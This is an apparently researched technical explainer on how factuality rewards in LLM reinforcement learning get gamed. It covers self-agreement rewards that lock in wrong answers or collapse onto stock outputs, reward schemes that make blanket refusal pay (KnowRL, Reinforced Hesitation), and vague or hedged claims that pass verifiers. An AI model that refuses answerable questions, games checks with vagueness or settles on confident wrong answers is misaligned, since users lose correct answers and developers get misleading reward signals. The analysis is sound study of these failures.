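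Known answers greatly change what such a reward favours. In the bridge example, a gold answer of 1913 gives no credit to 1912, "in the 1910s" or "I don't know", however consistently the model repeats them. The gold answer also breaks the ties in the five-policy table, which the three hallucination checks cannot do by themselves. Good results from these pairings are therefore weak evidence about open-ended questions, where no gold answer exists and a developer has to rely on the checks alone.

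## What happens when a model is trained to agree with itself?

Because semantic entropy is the same for every response to a question, a designer who wants to reward low entropy has to turn it into a score that differs between responses. The formula already contains one, because entropy is an average:

$$H = \sum_c p_c\,(-\ln p_c)$$

Each sample contributes $-\ln p_c$ to the entropy, where $p_c$ is the share of samples in its meaning group. Samples in large groups contribute little, so entropy falls as the policy produces more of them. Any reward that rises with $p_c$ encourages this shift.

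*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* uses the simplest such reward, $p_c$ itself, in an algorithm called Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization (EMPO). In the bridge example, this reward equals each response's self-consistency score: 0.5 for 1912, 0.3 for 1913 and 0.2 for 1915. The two differ only in how a program decides that two answers match, and they are nearly identical on mathematics problems, where EMPO compares final answers with parsing rules. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes EMPO as soft majority voting. Ordinary majority voting gives a reward of 1 to every response with the most common answer and 0 to the rest.

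Two of the three checks in a combined reward built this way therefore measure almost the same thing. If the checks have equal weights, agreement gets two thirds of the total weight and claim verification gets one third.

### How an answer's share grows

A simplified model of training shows what rewarding agreement does to a single question. Suppose each answer has its own adjustable probability, and each update multiplies that probability by $1 + \eta A_c$, where $\eta$ is a small step size and $A_c$ is the answer's advantage. Under EMPO's reward, the group's mean reward is the sum of the squared shares, so the share of answer $c$ changes by

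$$\Delta p_c = \eta\, p_c\Big(p_c - \sum_k p_k^2\Big)$$

In the bridge example, the squared shares sum to 0.38. The wrong answer, 1912, has a share of 0.5, which is above 0.38, so its share grows. The correct answer, 1913, has a share of only 0.3, so its share shrinks. The answer that starts with the largest share always has the largest advantage, so it stays in the lead and its share approaches 1.

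Accuracy can rise before it falls. If the starting shares were 0.45 for 1912, 0.40 for 1913 (the correct answer) and 0.15 for 1915, the sum of squares would be 0.385. Because 0.40 is above that, the correct answer would at first gain share from 1915. Its share would then fall to zero as 1912's rose to 1.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) state a similar result for majority voting in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*. Their proposition is that training drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, and that reward hacking follows if this answer is wrong.

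To limit the damage, EMPO skips questions whose entropy is very high or very low. Very high entropy suggests that even the most common answer is unreliable, and training further on questions with very low entropy risks overconfidence. The bridge question has an entropy of 1.03 nats out of a possible 2.30, which is the moderate level the filter is designed to keep. If the lower limit were 0.5 nats, the filter would keep the question until 1912 made up about 85% of the samples.

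EMPO also depends on the model that groups the answers. When DeBERTa, a small language model with 300 million parameters, did the grouping, training on free-form questions often led to reward hacking. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to compare answers solved this well enough for training to work.

### How much weight retrieval needs

Retrieval can reverse the growth of the wrong answer, 1912. Suppose an answer supported by the retrieved text earns a bonus $w$ on top of its share. Then 1912 still earns 0.5, while 1913 earns $0.3 + w$, so 1913 gains on 1912 if $w$ exceeds 0.2, the difference between their shares.

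The answer 1913 needs a slightly higher weight to win in the end. At first, 1912 and 1913 both take share from 1915, and 1912 can widen its lead over 1913 in percentage points even while 1913 grows faster in proportion. Following the growth equation step by step puts the required weight between 0.22 and 0.23.

Equal weights on the three checks correspond to a bonus of $w = 0.5$, which is enough in the bridge example. If 80% of the samples said 1912 and 10% said 1913, the bonus would have to exceed 0.7. Under majority voting, when 1912 reliably wins the vote, it earns 1 and 1913 earns only $w$, so the bonus has to exceed 1.

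All of this assumes that retrieval is right. The table shows each answer's initial rate of change in share, in units of the step size, when $w = 0.5$.

| What retrieval supports | 1912 | 1913 | 1915 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1913 | −0.015 | +0.081 | −0.066 |
| Nothing | +0.060 | −0.024 | −0.036 |
| 1912 and 1913 | +0.110 | +0.006 | −0.116 |
| Only 1912 | +0.185 | −0.099 | −0.086 |

If the search finds nothing, no answer gets the bonus and training proceeds as if there were no retrieval. This is probably common for obscure facts, since search results left 42% of claims undecided in the VeriScore study. If retrieval wrongly supports 1912, perhaps because a web page repeats the same mistake, the wrong answer grows three times as fast as it would without retrieval. Supporting both years is also harmful because the two bonuses cancel out and 1912 keeps its original lead.

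### Early gains

Under the growth equation, the most common answer to each question takes over, so a model would end up as accurate on single samples as its majority vote was at the start. Majority voting is often much more accurate than single samples, as it was for PaLM on grade-school mathematics. Training on agreement could therefore raise overall accuracy, and the trained model would not need to sample many answers to get that gain.

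Experiments show large early gains. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, using majority votes among its own answers in place of known answers. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate as before on three held-out sets of competition problems. With two of the three training sets, it essentially matched a model trained on known answers. With the hardest set, DAPO (17,398 problems), it reached about 75% of that model's final performance.

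The table gives the percentage of correct answers in three other experiments. The first two rows are from EMPO. The third is from a majority-vote baseline that Zhang and colleagues ran, and the fourth is from a majority-vote baseline in *From the Inside Out* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Test | Before training | Trained on agreement | Trained on known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
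| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Five mathematics sets | 30.7 | 48.1 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 32.1 | 50.1 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | MATH-500, competition problems | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AIME 2024, harder competition problems | 7.5 | 22.1 | 62.7 |

Yang and colleagues trained on the test questions themselves, and the 62.7% in the last row is an upper bound they got by giving the model the answers. It therefore overstates how much known answers would help on new problems.

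Part of the improvement comes from drawing out abilities the models already had. Five worked examples in the prompt raised the untrained Qwen2.5-7B to 46.8% on MMLU-Pro, almost as much as EMPO did. The untrained 3-billion-parameter version scored 35.3% with examples alone, slightly above the 34.1% it reached with EMPO. In the EMPO experiments, the untrained model solved about as many mathematics problems as the trained one when both were given many attempts at each problem.

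These tests mostly measure reasoning, where different sound arguments can lead to the same answer. A model recalling the year a bridge was built may have only a stronger or weaker memory to rely on. Gains on mathematics are therefore weak evidence that training a model to agree with itself would improve its factual recall.

### Why wrong votes can do little harm

The growth equation treats each question separately, but a language model uses the same parameters for all of them. Each question in a training batch contributes an update to those parameters, and the algorithm applies the sum. In the models that Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) tested in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, a question's own responses accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, and almost all of the change came from the other questions in the batch.

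Wilson and colleagues compared the summed push from majority votes with that from known answers. After correcting for sampling noise, the two pointed in the same direction, within the margin of error, on all five models. Correct answers pushed in a shared direction, while wrong votes largely cancelled out because their directions were unrelated across questions.

In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, yet the update made a correct answer more likely on 82% of them. Among 66 hard held-out problems on which the model's majority answer was wrong, 13 had a correct majority after 20 training steps. Under the growth equation alone, a correct answer could never overtake the majority answer.

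Training with known answers still worked better over the whole run. On MATH-500, the accuracy of a 64-sample vote rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote training and to 84.5% with known answers. The runs were also short, and wrong votes accumulated slightly faster from step to step than random errors would have.

Errors may not cancel when they share a feature, such as response length. When Wilson and colleagues reversed 20% of the correct labels at random, the direction of the update stayed the same. They then reversed 20% by length, marking the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right. The cosine between the resulting update and the correct one, which is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are unrelated, fell to 0.29. When they reversed 31% this way, the cosine was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the correct one.

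A reward close to EMPO's, tested by Wilson and colleagues, also deviated slightly. It rewards the answer given by one randomly chosen response, so each answer's average reward is proportional to the share of responses that give it. Its cosine was 0.96, with a confidence interval below 1, because frequent answers receive more reward on every question, including those where the majority is right.

They expect majority voting to fail on widely held misconceptions, where errors do lean the same way. Ordinary factual questions raise a different problem, because learning the dates of other bridges doesn't help a model date this one, whereas practice on one equation can help it solve another. Even if wrong votes on a batch of dates cancelled out, the other dates would probably do little to correct the answer 1912.

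### Collapse onto one answer

Shared parameters also allow a worse outcome than the growth equation implies. A model can earn the full reward without solving anything by giving the same answer to every question, because its samples then always agree. Zhang and colleagues give the example of answering 0 to every mathematics problem.

Shafayat and colleagues observed this on DAPO. Accuracy on the held-out problems peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then fell sharply. At the same point, the majority-vote reward jumped and the policy moved abruptly away from the original model. The responses had become strings of nearly random tokens followed by one stock answer, almost regardless of the problem. When the reward was based on known answers instead, accuracy kept improving slowly.

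Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found the same failure outside mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 1,024 science problems with majority votes. Accuracy rose, then collapsed after 500 steps as the policy converged on a single output that maximised agreement.

Majority voting produced lasting gains only for the mathematics-specialised models in that study. Prior training also affected the results for Llama-3.2-3B, which improved under majority voting after supervised training on written-out reasoning, but not after training on the same problems with final solutions alone.

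*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports a sharp decline in voting accuracy, meaning how often the majority answer is right, during majority-vote training on MATH, a set of competition problems. It tested Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base. The growth equation doesn't account for this decline, because in it the leading answer never changes and voting accuracy stays constant. Correct majorities must have turned into wrong ones, which suggests that training on some questions damaged the answers to others.

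On small sets of questions, the result looks more like what the equation describes. When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024, the share of samples that agreed with the majority quickly reached its maximum, and accuracy stopped improving at around step 125. The model had settled on its answers, many of them wrong, and had little left to learn from agreement. Shafayat and colleagues trained on the same 30 problems, and their model also settled on a single answer to nearly every problem, but its accuracy did not fall.

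Shafayat et al. suggest an explanation. Once all samples agree on a small set of problems, the advantages are zero and training stops changing the model. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the samples disagree, and the model can easily remove the disagreement by giving the same stock answer to all of them. He et al. found a rise followed by a fall with every reward they tested that came only from the model itself. The timing depended mainly on the starting model, not on engineering choices.

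A model trained for factuality could settle on a less conspicuous stock answer than 0. If it answers every question with "I don't know", its answers are perfectly consistent, and retrieval might not penalise them, though it would reject 0 as the answer to most questions.

### Preventing the collapse

Shafayat and colleagues tried several remedies. Stopping early worked well, and labels for 1% of the training problems were enough to decide when to stop. Training only on the easiest third of DAPO, chosen by how strongly the original model's samples agreed, also delayed the collapse and let accuracy keep improving. On factual questions, however, this method would also select questions that the model consistently gets wrong, because its repeated answers make them look easy.

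They also took the majority votes from a frozen copy of the original model. This made training more stable, because the policy could no longer change the answers it was rewarded for matching, and performance was about the same as with live votes. But if the frozen vote was for 1912, the policy would be rewarded for answering 1912 for the whole run. Wilson and colleagues found that frozen votes were nearly as accurate as live ones but provided much less of the useful update, so the evidence on how well they work is mixed.

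*Co-rewarding* compares answers across different wordings of a question, giving a response a higher reward if it also matches the majority answer to a rephrased version. Voting accuracy stayed stable with this method in the runs where it declined with majority voting. The comparison would catch an answer that depends on the wording, but not a model that gives 1912 however the question is phrased.

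A more general approach is to preserve the variety of the samples during fine-tuning, which would also protect the detectors. The entropy of the model's answers to the bridge question indicated that the answer was doubtful, but that sign disappears once the model always answers 1912.

The KL penalty is one way to preserve variety, since it holds the policy near the original model. In the simplified setting, training on agreement with a penalty of strength $\beta$ settles where

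$$p_c \propto q_c\, e^{\,p_c/\beta}$$

and $q_c$ is the answer's share in the original model. At DeepSeek's setting of 0.04, 1912 still ends with practically all of the samples. With $\beta = 1$, which is 25 times stronger, it stops at about 59%, and 1913 falls to 25%. A strong penalty therefore keeps the warning but does not correct the answer. Shafayat and colleagues used a coefficient of only 0.001, and EMPO removes the penalty altogether.

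Other methods try to preserve variety directly. Yang and colleagues make smaller updates on questions with very few distinct answers, and also weight the votes by the model's confidence. Together these changes raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 22.1% to 23.5%. Zhang and colleagues reward the model when its intermediate steps point to the final answer, and add a bonus for unlikely reasoning steps. Their reward stayed more accurate during training than majority voting, and the model reached 68.2% on MATH-500, compared with 67.8% for majority voting.

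Variety alone does not indicate accuracy. When Rahman and colleagues trained models on eight mathematics problems with known answers, Llama produced more varied responses than Qwen but improved less on new problems. Many of Llama's correct answers came with reasoning that did not support them. Detectors based on sampling need a specific kind of variety, in which wrong answers differ from one another while right answers agree.

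*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* uses correctness labels towards that goal. A simple reward of this type would give $1 + p_c$ for a right answer and $-p_c$ for a wrong one. On the bridge question, 1913 would get 1.3, 1915 would get −0.2 and 1912 would get −0.5, so the most common wrong answer would lose share fastest. If the model never produced 1913, the reward would push the wrong years towards equal shares, which would raise the entropy and let a detector flag the question.

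Open-ended questions have no such labels, and retrieval is a risky substitute. If a search finds no support for any answer, this reward treats every answer as wrong and penalises the most common one most. If the model had been consistently stating an obscure fact correctly, training would make its answers vary and lower its confidence in the correct one.

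## Why can making fewer claims or refusing to answer raise the reward?

A response that makes a single claim the model is certain of has a factual precision of 1. A response with fifty claims, each with an 80% chance of being right, has an expected precision of 0.8, even though it contains about forty true claims. Precision is an average, so adding a claim raises it only if that claim is more likely to be right than the ones already there. If a response has $S$ supported claims out of $T$, and a new claim has probability $q$ of being supported, then

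$$\frac{S+q}{T+1} > \frac{S}{T} \quad\text{exactly when}\quad q > \frac{S}{T}$$

Removing the least certain claim from a response raises its expected precision, and so does removing the next, until all the remaining claims are equally certain. A veto on any false claim strengthens the incentive to remove claims, because fifty independent claims that are each 80% likely to be right would all be right in only about one response in 70,000.

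Longer responses tend to have lower precision. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) measured a precision of about 94.5% for biographies of 100 words, 92.2% for 200 words and 90.5% for around 500 words. A reward based on precision would favour the shortest biographies, even though the longest would contain almost five times as many true claims if the number of claims grows in proportion to length.

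Shorter answers also agree with each other more easily. Suppose responses to the bridge question name the architect as well as the year, and the answers about the architect are also split 50/30/20, independently of the year. The most common combination then has a self-consistency of 0.25, compared with 0.5 for the year alone. Because the entropies of independent claims add up, the semantic entropy doubles from 1.03 to 2.06 nats. Leaving out the architect reverses both changes. Averaging entropy over claims, as Farquhar and colleagues do for biographies, removes the effect of length itself, but dropping the claim with the highest entropy still lowers the average.

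### Length collapse

A measured error rate can fall just because there is less text to check. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained models at Meta to decide whether posts break a policy. The models wrote out their reasoning, then gave a true-or-false verdict, and the simplest reward depended only on whether the verdict was right. During training, the reasoning shrank from roughly 250 words to fewer than 50, and some explanations became almost empty.

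Automatic judges found fewer factual errors as the outputs became shorter. Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement largely to the shorter outputs making fewer factual statements, and report that the reasoning was no better grounded in the policy. Their reward did not measure factuality, so training wasn't rewarding the models for evading the judges. But if a developer had used the judges' error rate as a factuality reward, it would have reinforced the same collapse in output.

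### Scoring a response with no claims

Precision is undefined for a response with no claims, so the developer has to choose its score. If that score is 0, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected reward than a refusal. If it is 1, a refusal has a higher expected reward than any answer the model isn't certain of.

Another option is to exclude refusals. In GRPO, the advantages of the remaining responses then sum to zero, so in the simplified model of training used for the bridge question, training shifts probability among the answers without changing the probability of refusing. Exclusion has a larger effect on evaluation, because the score covers only the prompts the model answered.

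In tests by Amatya and colleagues, their version of FAITH had a precision of 0.101 when claim-free responses were counted as 0 and 0.781 when they were excluded. These figures imply that only about 13% of its responses contained any claims. On the same fact-seeking instructions, the untrained model averaged 29 claims per response and had a precision of 0.618 with claim-free responses counted as 0. The trained model therefore looks much worse than the untrained one when claim-free responses are counted as 0, and much better when they are excluded.

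### When refusing pays

The conventions above are special cases of a general rule. Suppose a correct answer earns $c$, a wrong answer earns $-w$ and a refusal earns $a$. If the model would be right with probability $p$, answering has an expected reward of $pc - (1-p)w$. Refusing is better when this is less than $a$, which rearranges to

$$p < \frac{a+w}{c+w}$$

The rule goes back to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on when a classifier should decline to give a label. Published rewards set different thresholds. *TruthRL* (2025) gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for expressing uncertainty and −1 for a wrong answer. For the same three outcomes, *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gives +2, +1 and −1. The Reinforced Hesitation method in *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) gives +1, 0 and $-\lambda$, where the developer chooses the penalty $\lambda$.

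| Reward | Correct | Refusal | Wrong | Refusing pays below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim verification, no claims scored 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Claim verification, no claims scored 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| TruthRL | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| KnowRL | 2 | 1 | −1 | 67% |
| Reinforced Hesitation, $\lambda = 10$ | 1 | 0 | −10 | 91% |

*TIAR* (2026) criticises TruthRL for using the same 50% threshold regardless of how hard the questions are. It proposes a refusal reward that falls from 1 when all the model's attempts fail to −1 when they all succeed, passing through 0 when half succeed. However, answering and refusing still earn the same reward at a 50% success rate, so the better choice for each question is unchanged. The new reward only increases the loss from making the worse choice. For example, refusing a question that the model always gets right now earns 2 points less than answering it, instead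 of 1 point less.

Agreement checks make refusing more attractive because refusals all mean the same thing. If the reward is the equal-weight mean of the three checks from the bridge example, with live sampling and a verification score of 0 for refusals, a policy that always refuses gets 0.67. A policy that gives the right answer seven times in ten, and three different wrong answers once each, gets only 0.60. With eight right answers in ten and two different wrong ones, it gets 0.73, so the break-even accuracy is between 70% and 80%. With verification alone, refusing would never give a higher reward than answering.

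This advantage appears only once refusals are common. A single refusal in a group of ten has a self-consistency of 0.1, so a live check discourages refusing at first and helps entrench it later.

### KnowRL

KnowRL trains reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. Besides the correctness reward in the table, it gives +1 or −1 for format and up to 1 point depending on the share of facts in the reasoning that a knowledge base supports.

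On 300 questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult short factual questions, KnowRL reduced the wrong answers of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from 78.00% to 57.67%, while refusals rose from 20.33% to 40.67%. That leaves about five correct answers both before and after training, so the whole reduction in errors came from additional refusals.

For comparison, Ren and colleagues trained another model, Skywork-OR1-7B-Preview, to prefer responses with high FActScores. Wrong answers fell from 76.33% to 43.33%, the lowest rate of any method they tried on that model. But refusals rose from 21.33% to 56.33%, and correct answers fell from seven to one out of 300.

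Setting the refusal reward to −1 encouraged guessing instead. A refusal then earned the same as a wrong answer, so guessing was never worse than refusing, however unlikely the guess was to be correct. Refusals rose early in training and later fell as the model returned to guessing, which Ren and colleagues call reward hacking. They attribute the early caution to the penalty for wrong answers, but that can't fully explain it because refusing carried the same penalty.

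In Amatya and colleagues' first four runs trying to reproduce KnowRL, the model refused 97% to 100% of questions in the last fifth of training, and its outputs shrank from 344 to 89 tokens. The runs differed in whether they began with a "cold start", a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning, and in whether they used the settings in the paper or those in the released code, whose learning rate is ten times higher. The table compares these four runs with a later, stable one.

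| Cold start | Settings | Refusals, first fifth | Refusals, middle fifth | Refusals, last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Paper | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| No | Paper | 7.2% | 33.7% | 96.8% |
| No | Paper, factuality input repaired | 7.4% | 82.2% | 98.3% |
| No | Released code | 65.2% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Yes | Released code | 0.9% | 85.2% | 98.4% |

The repair fixed a formatting error that had cut the number of facts reaching the factuality check from 11.8 to 5.3 per response. This restored the factuality signal but did not prevent the collapse, and the reward formula suggests why. In the version that Amatya and colleagues describe, the factuality term applies only to wrong answers, so a wrong answer with perfectly supported reasoning earns $-1 + 1 = 0$, less than the 1 point for refusing. Even with a perfect factuality score, the model would need a 50% chance of being correct, down from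 67%, for answering to earn as much as refusing.

Only the run with a cold start and the paper's settings avoided the collapse. The reward still favoured refusing in that run, which ended with an average total reward of about −0.64, while even a badly formatted refusal would have earned 0. The run probably avoided the collapse because the model rarely tried refusing, and GRPO cannot reinforce a response that it never samples. One cold-start model refused 3.7% of 300 test questions, down from 22.7% before the cold start.

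Amatya and colleagues also tested the trained model the KnowRL team released. On 500 SimpleQA questions, it scored 5.71, up from 2.00 for the original model, which is close to the published improvement from 1.92 to 4.56. The score is the percentage of attempted questions answered correctly, so it leaves out refusals, which rose from 10.2% to 93.0%. The original model answered nine of 449 attempted questions correctly, and the trained model answered two of 35.

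### How refusal spreads to questions the model can answer

The threshold rule assumes that a model decides separately for each question whether to answer. But the model uses the same parameters for every question, so learning to refuse hard questions can also make it refuse easy ones.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, using Qwen2.5-1.5B and a reward like Reinforced Hesitation's. They mixed easy and hard trivia questions so that answering all of them would lose reward on average, and made the model's first token a choice between answering and refusing. In all three runs, the model's median probability of answering 500 held-out questions of the kind it usually got right fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

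In control runs, Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else. The median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000, so the refusals of easy questions in the other runs had spread from the hard ones.

The KL penalty, which should hold the policy near its starting point, failed to stop this. If the model answers with probability $\sigma(v) = 1/(1+e^{-v})$, where $v$ is a score that training adjusts, the combined push on $v$ is

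$$\sigma(v)\,\big(1-\sigma(v)\big)\,\big[m - \beta\,(v - v_0)\big]$$

Here $m$ is the expected reward for answering, $v_0$ is the starting value of $v$, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The factor in front reaches 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but is only about 0.008 when it answers 0.8% of the time. A small factor weakens the effects of both the reward and the penalty, so the model can remain stuck rarely answering, even on questions where answering would raise the reward.

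A 7-billion-parameter model stopped answering within ten training steps, then began answering many of the easy questions again after roughly 6,000 more. A developer watching the average reward might not notice such a collapse, because the reward rises from a negative value towards zero as the model stops answering.

Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation causes another problem. If only one of the $G$ responses in a group gives an answer and the rest refuse, its advantage is $+\sqrt{G-1}$ if it is right and $-\sqrt{G-1}$ if it is wrong, whatever the size of the penalty. A penalty of 10 then has the same effect as a penalty of 1, and the confidence threshold for answering falls from 91% to 50%.

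Che and colleagues chose their question mixture to meet the conditions for collapse, and did not test refusals written freely in the text. Results on a more ordinary task were mixed. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics problems, which it initially answered with 70.1% accuracy. At that accuracy, refusing earns more reward on average than answering if the penalty for a wrong answer is above $0.701/0.299$, or 2.34. With a penalty about four times as high, two runs collapsed until the model answered at most 3% of the problems.

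In a run with a penalty of about 2.9, still above the critical value, the model kept answering. Bottman and Oblomkov describe such cases as a race, in which training can raise the model's accuracy above the threshold (here about 75%) before refusals replace the answers. They confirmed this explanation with control runs on a logic task but ran no such control for the mathematics problems.

### How the size of the penalty changes abstention

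Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. They varied the penalty and kept the other training settings nearly constant. With no penalty, about 15% of answers were wrong and the model almost never declined to answer. Penalties of 1, 2 and 5 reduced wrong answers to below 2%, and the model declined 5% to 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of the hard ones. At a penalty of 20, it declined every puzzle.

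At a penalty of 10, abstention on easy puzzles jumped to 97% around step 80, then fell back to 10% by step 300. A developer who stopped the run around step 80 would have had a model that refused almost every puzzle.

The table gives results for a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on difficult competition mathematics.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Abstaining pays below | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Accuracy when answering |
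|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.48% | 0.08% | 11.44% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 87.61% | 6.13% | 6.25% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 85.78% | 8.16% | 6.05% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 81.81% | 12.96% | 5.23% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 62.85% | 34.39% | 2.75% | 95.8% |

Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 removed 5.2 percentage points of wrong answers and less than one point of correct ones. Raising it from 5 to 10 removed another 2.5 points of wrong answers but also 19 points of correct ones, or about eight correct answers for each error avoided. That trade still raises the reward, because at a penalty of 10 one error cancels out ten correct answers.

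High penalties for wrong answers were less workable for factual recall. On multiple-choice medical questions, Qwen3-1.7B had an accuracy of 50.1% without a penalty. With a penalty of 5, it answered only 7% of the questions and got 87.0% of those right. With a penalty of 10, it declined to answer more than 99%. At that penalty, abstaining has a higher expected reward than answering when the chance of being correct is below 90.9%, and none of the medical models reached that accuracy even on the questions they answered.

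### Telling calibrated abstention from evasion

Declining to answer is often right. A model that gets 2% of SimpleQA questions right gives about 49 false answers for every true one, so refusing most of the questions spares users many errors and loses few correct answers. A high refusal rate alone is therefore not a sign of reward hacking. Calibrated abstention means declining the questions the model would probably get wrong and answering the rest.

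One test is whether accuracy on the remaining answers rises. If a model refused at random, the numbers of correct and wrong answers would fall in proportion and this accuracy would stay the same. The other test is how many correct answers remain, because a model can raise its accuracy by answering only one very easy question.

The table shows the results of both tests for five comparisons. FLAME trains models to prefer responses with higher factual precision. Amatya and colleagues tested it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The baseline is the model trained with no penalty in the Reinforced Hesitation rows, and the untrained model in the other rows.

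| Training and test | Refusals | Correct, of all questions | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowRL, released model, SimpleQA | 10.2% → 93.0% | 1.8% → 0.4% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
| KnowRL on Skywork, Chinese SimpleQA | 35.0% → 68.3% | 7.1% → 3.3% | 11.0% → 10.3% |
| FLAME, SimpleQA | 81.2% → 85.1% | 3.4% → 3.2% | 18.1% → 21.5% |
| Reinforced Hesitation, $\lambda = 1$, mathematics | 0.1% → 6.1% | 88.5% → 87.6% | 88.6% → 93.3% |
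| Reinforced Hesitation, $\lambda = 10$, mathematics | 0.1% → 34.4% | 88.5% → 62.9% | 88.6% → 95.8% |

KnowRL fails both tests on Chinese SimpleQA. After training, the Skywork model attempted about half as many questions as before, got about half as many right, and was no more accurate on those it attempted. Random refusal would produce the same result. Ren and colleagues nevertheless interpret the increase in refusals as a sign that the model had become more aware of what it does not know.

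The released model's rise from 2.0% to 5.7% is also weak evidence that it can select the questions it is more likely to get right. If it had picked its 35 attempts at random, it would have had roughly a one-in-six chance of getting at least two right.

Reinforced Hesitation with a penalty of 1 passes both tests. Mohamadi and colleagues also gave the problems it declined to a model trained without a penalty. That model solved 33.6% of them, compared with 88.5% of all problems, so the abstentions were concentrated on hard problems. At a penalty of 10, the unpenalised model could solve 75.2% of the declined problems.

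Some of those losses follow from the penalty. The unpenalised model solved one of the knights-and-knaves puzzles in 87.5% of attempts, and the model trained with a penalty of 10 always declined it. That success rate is below the 90.9% threshold, so declining was the better choice under that reward, and a developer who wanted the answer would have needed a lower penalty. The same model also declined in more than two thirds of its attempts at two puzzles that the unpenalised model always solved. The threshold does not justify those abstentions unless penalty training had made the model worse at solving the puzzles.

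*TruthRL* provides another sign that abstention is selective. Under its reward, abstention rose throughout training on one group of questions and fell on another, whereas a general drift towards refusing would have raised it on both.

All these tests require known answers. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) also uses them during training. It measures how often a search agent gets each question right before the agent learns to abstain, sets a lower refusal reward for questions the agent usually answers correctly, and adjusts that reward to keep the agent from refusing nearly every question. A developer without known answers might use the original model's self-consistency instead of its success rate. If that model had answered the bridge question with 1912 every time, its self-consistency would be high even though every answer was wrong, and training would penalise "I don't know".

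## Why do vague, hedged and trivial statements pass all three checks?

A model can raise its reward, without refusing to answer or writing less, by making statements that are hard to get wrong. In the bridge example, "in the 1910s" scores the same as the correct year on every check. Other vague answers can match correct, specific ones in the same way.

### Lower specificity

A vague answer is true whenever a specific answer that entails it is true. "In the 1910s" is right if the bridge opened in 1913 or any other year of that decade.

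Suppose a policy replaces each specific answer $c$ with a vaguer answer $g$. The share of $g$ is then the sum of the shares of all the answers it replaces, $p_g = \sum_{c \in g} p_c$, and

$$\sum_g p_g^2 \;\ge\; \sum_c p_c^2, \qquad H(g) \le H(c), \qquad \Pr(g \text{ is supported}) \ge \Pr(c \text{ is supported})$$

When a policy's answers become vaguer, average self-consistency can't fall, semantic entropy can't rise, and a verifier that reasons correctly accepts at least as many answers as before. Any aggregation rule that rises with each check's score, such as the mean, the minimum or the product, therefore rewards the vaguer policy at least as much as the more specific one.

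The table applies this to the bridge. In each row, the policy gives a coarser version of the year it would have reported. The last column is the equal-weight mean of the three scores.

| The policy reports | Shares of its answers | Self-consistency | Entropy (nats) | Supported | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The year | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.38 | 1.03 | 30% | 0.41 |
| "1912 or 1913", "1914 or 1915" | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 80% | 0.75 |
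| The decade | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 1 |
| The century | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 1 |

The policy has the same information about the bridge in all four rows. It also has no incentive to stop at the decade, because the checks score "in the twentieth century" just as highly.

The vague answer makes these gains only when it is common. Semantic entropy puts "1913" and "in the 1910s" in separate groups because the first entails the second but the second doesn't entail the first, so a few vague answers among many specific ones add disagreement. Under live checks, both answers pass verification and the more common one gets the higher reward. If the other answers keep their original proportions, the vague answer becomes more common than "1913" once it makes up more than 23% of the samples.

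That threshold is much lower on questions the model knows less about. Suppose a model answers "in the 1910s" 15% of the time and splits the rest evenly among the ten years of that decade. Each year gets 8.5%, so the vague answer already has the highest reward. Training would favour vagueness most on questions where the model's specific answers are scattered.

### Hedging

A hedge such as "may have" or "possibly" weakens a claim but leaves the detail in place. If the bridge opened in another year, "The bridge may have opened in 1912" still gives the reader the wrong date. Whether the hedge raises the reward depends largely on the program that extracts the claims.

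Suppose a response makes ten claims, of which evidence supports six, and the model hedges the other four.

| Treatment of hedged sentences | Claims checked | Claims accepted | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The extractor drops the hedge | 10 | 6 | 0.6 |
| The extractor keeps the hedge, and the verifier is strict | 10 | 6 | 0.6 |
| The extractor keeps the hedge, and the verifier is lenient | 10 | 10 | 1 |
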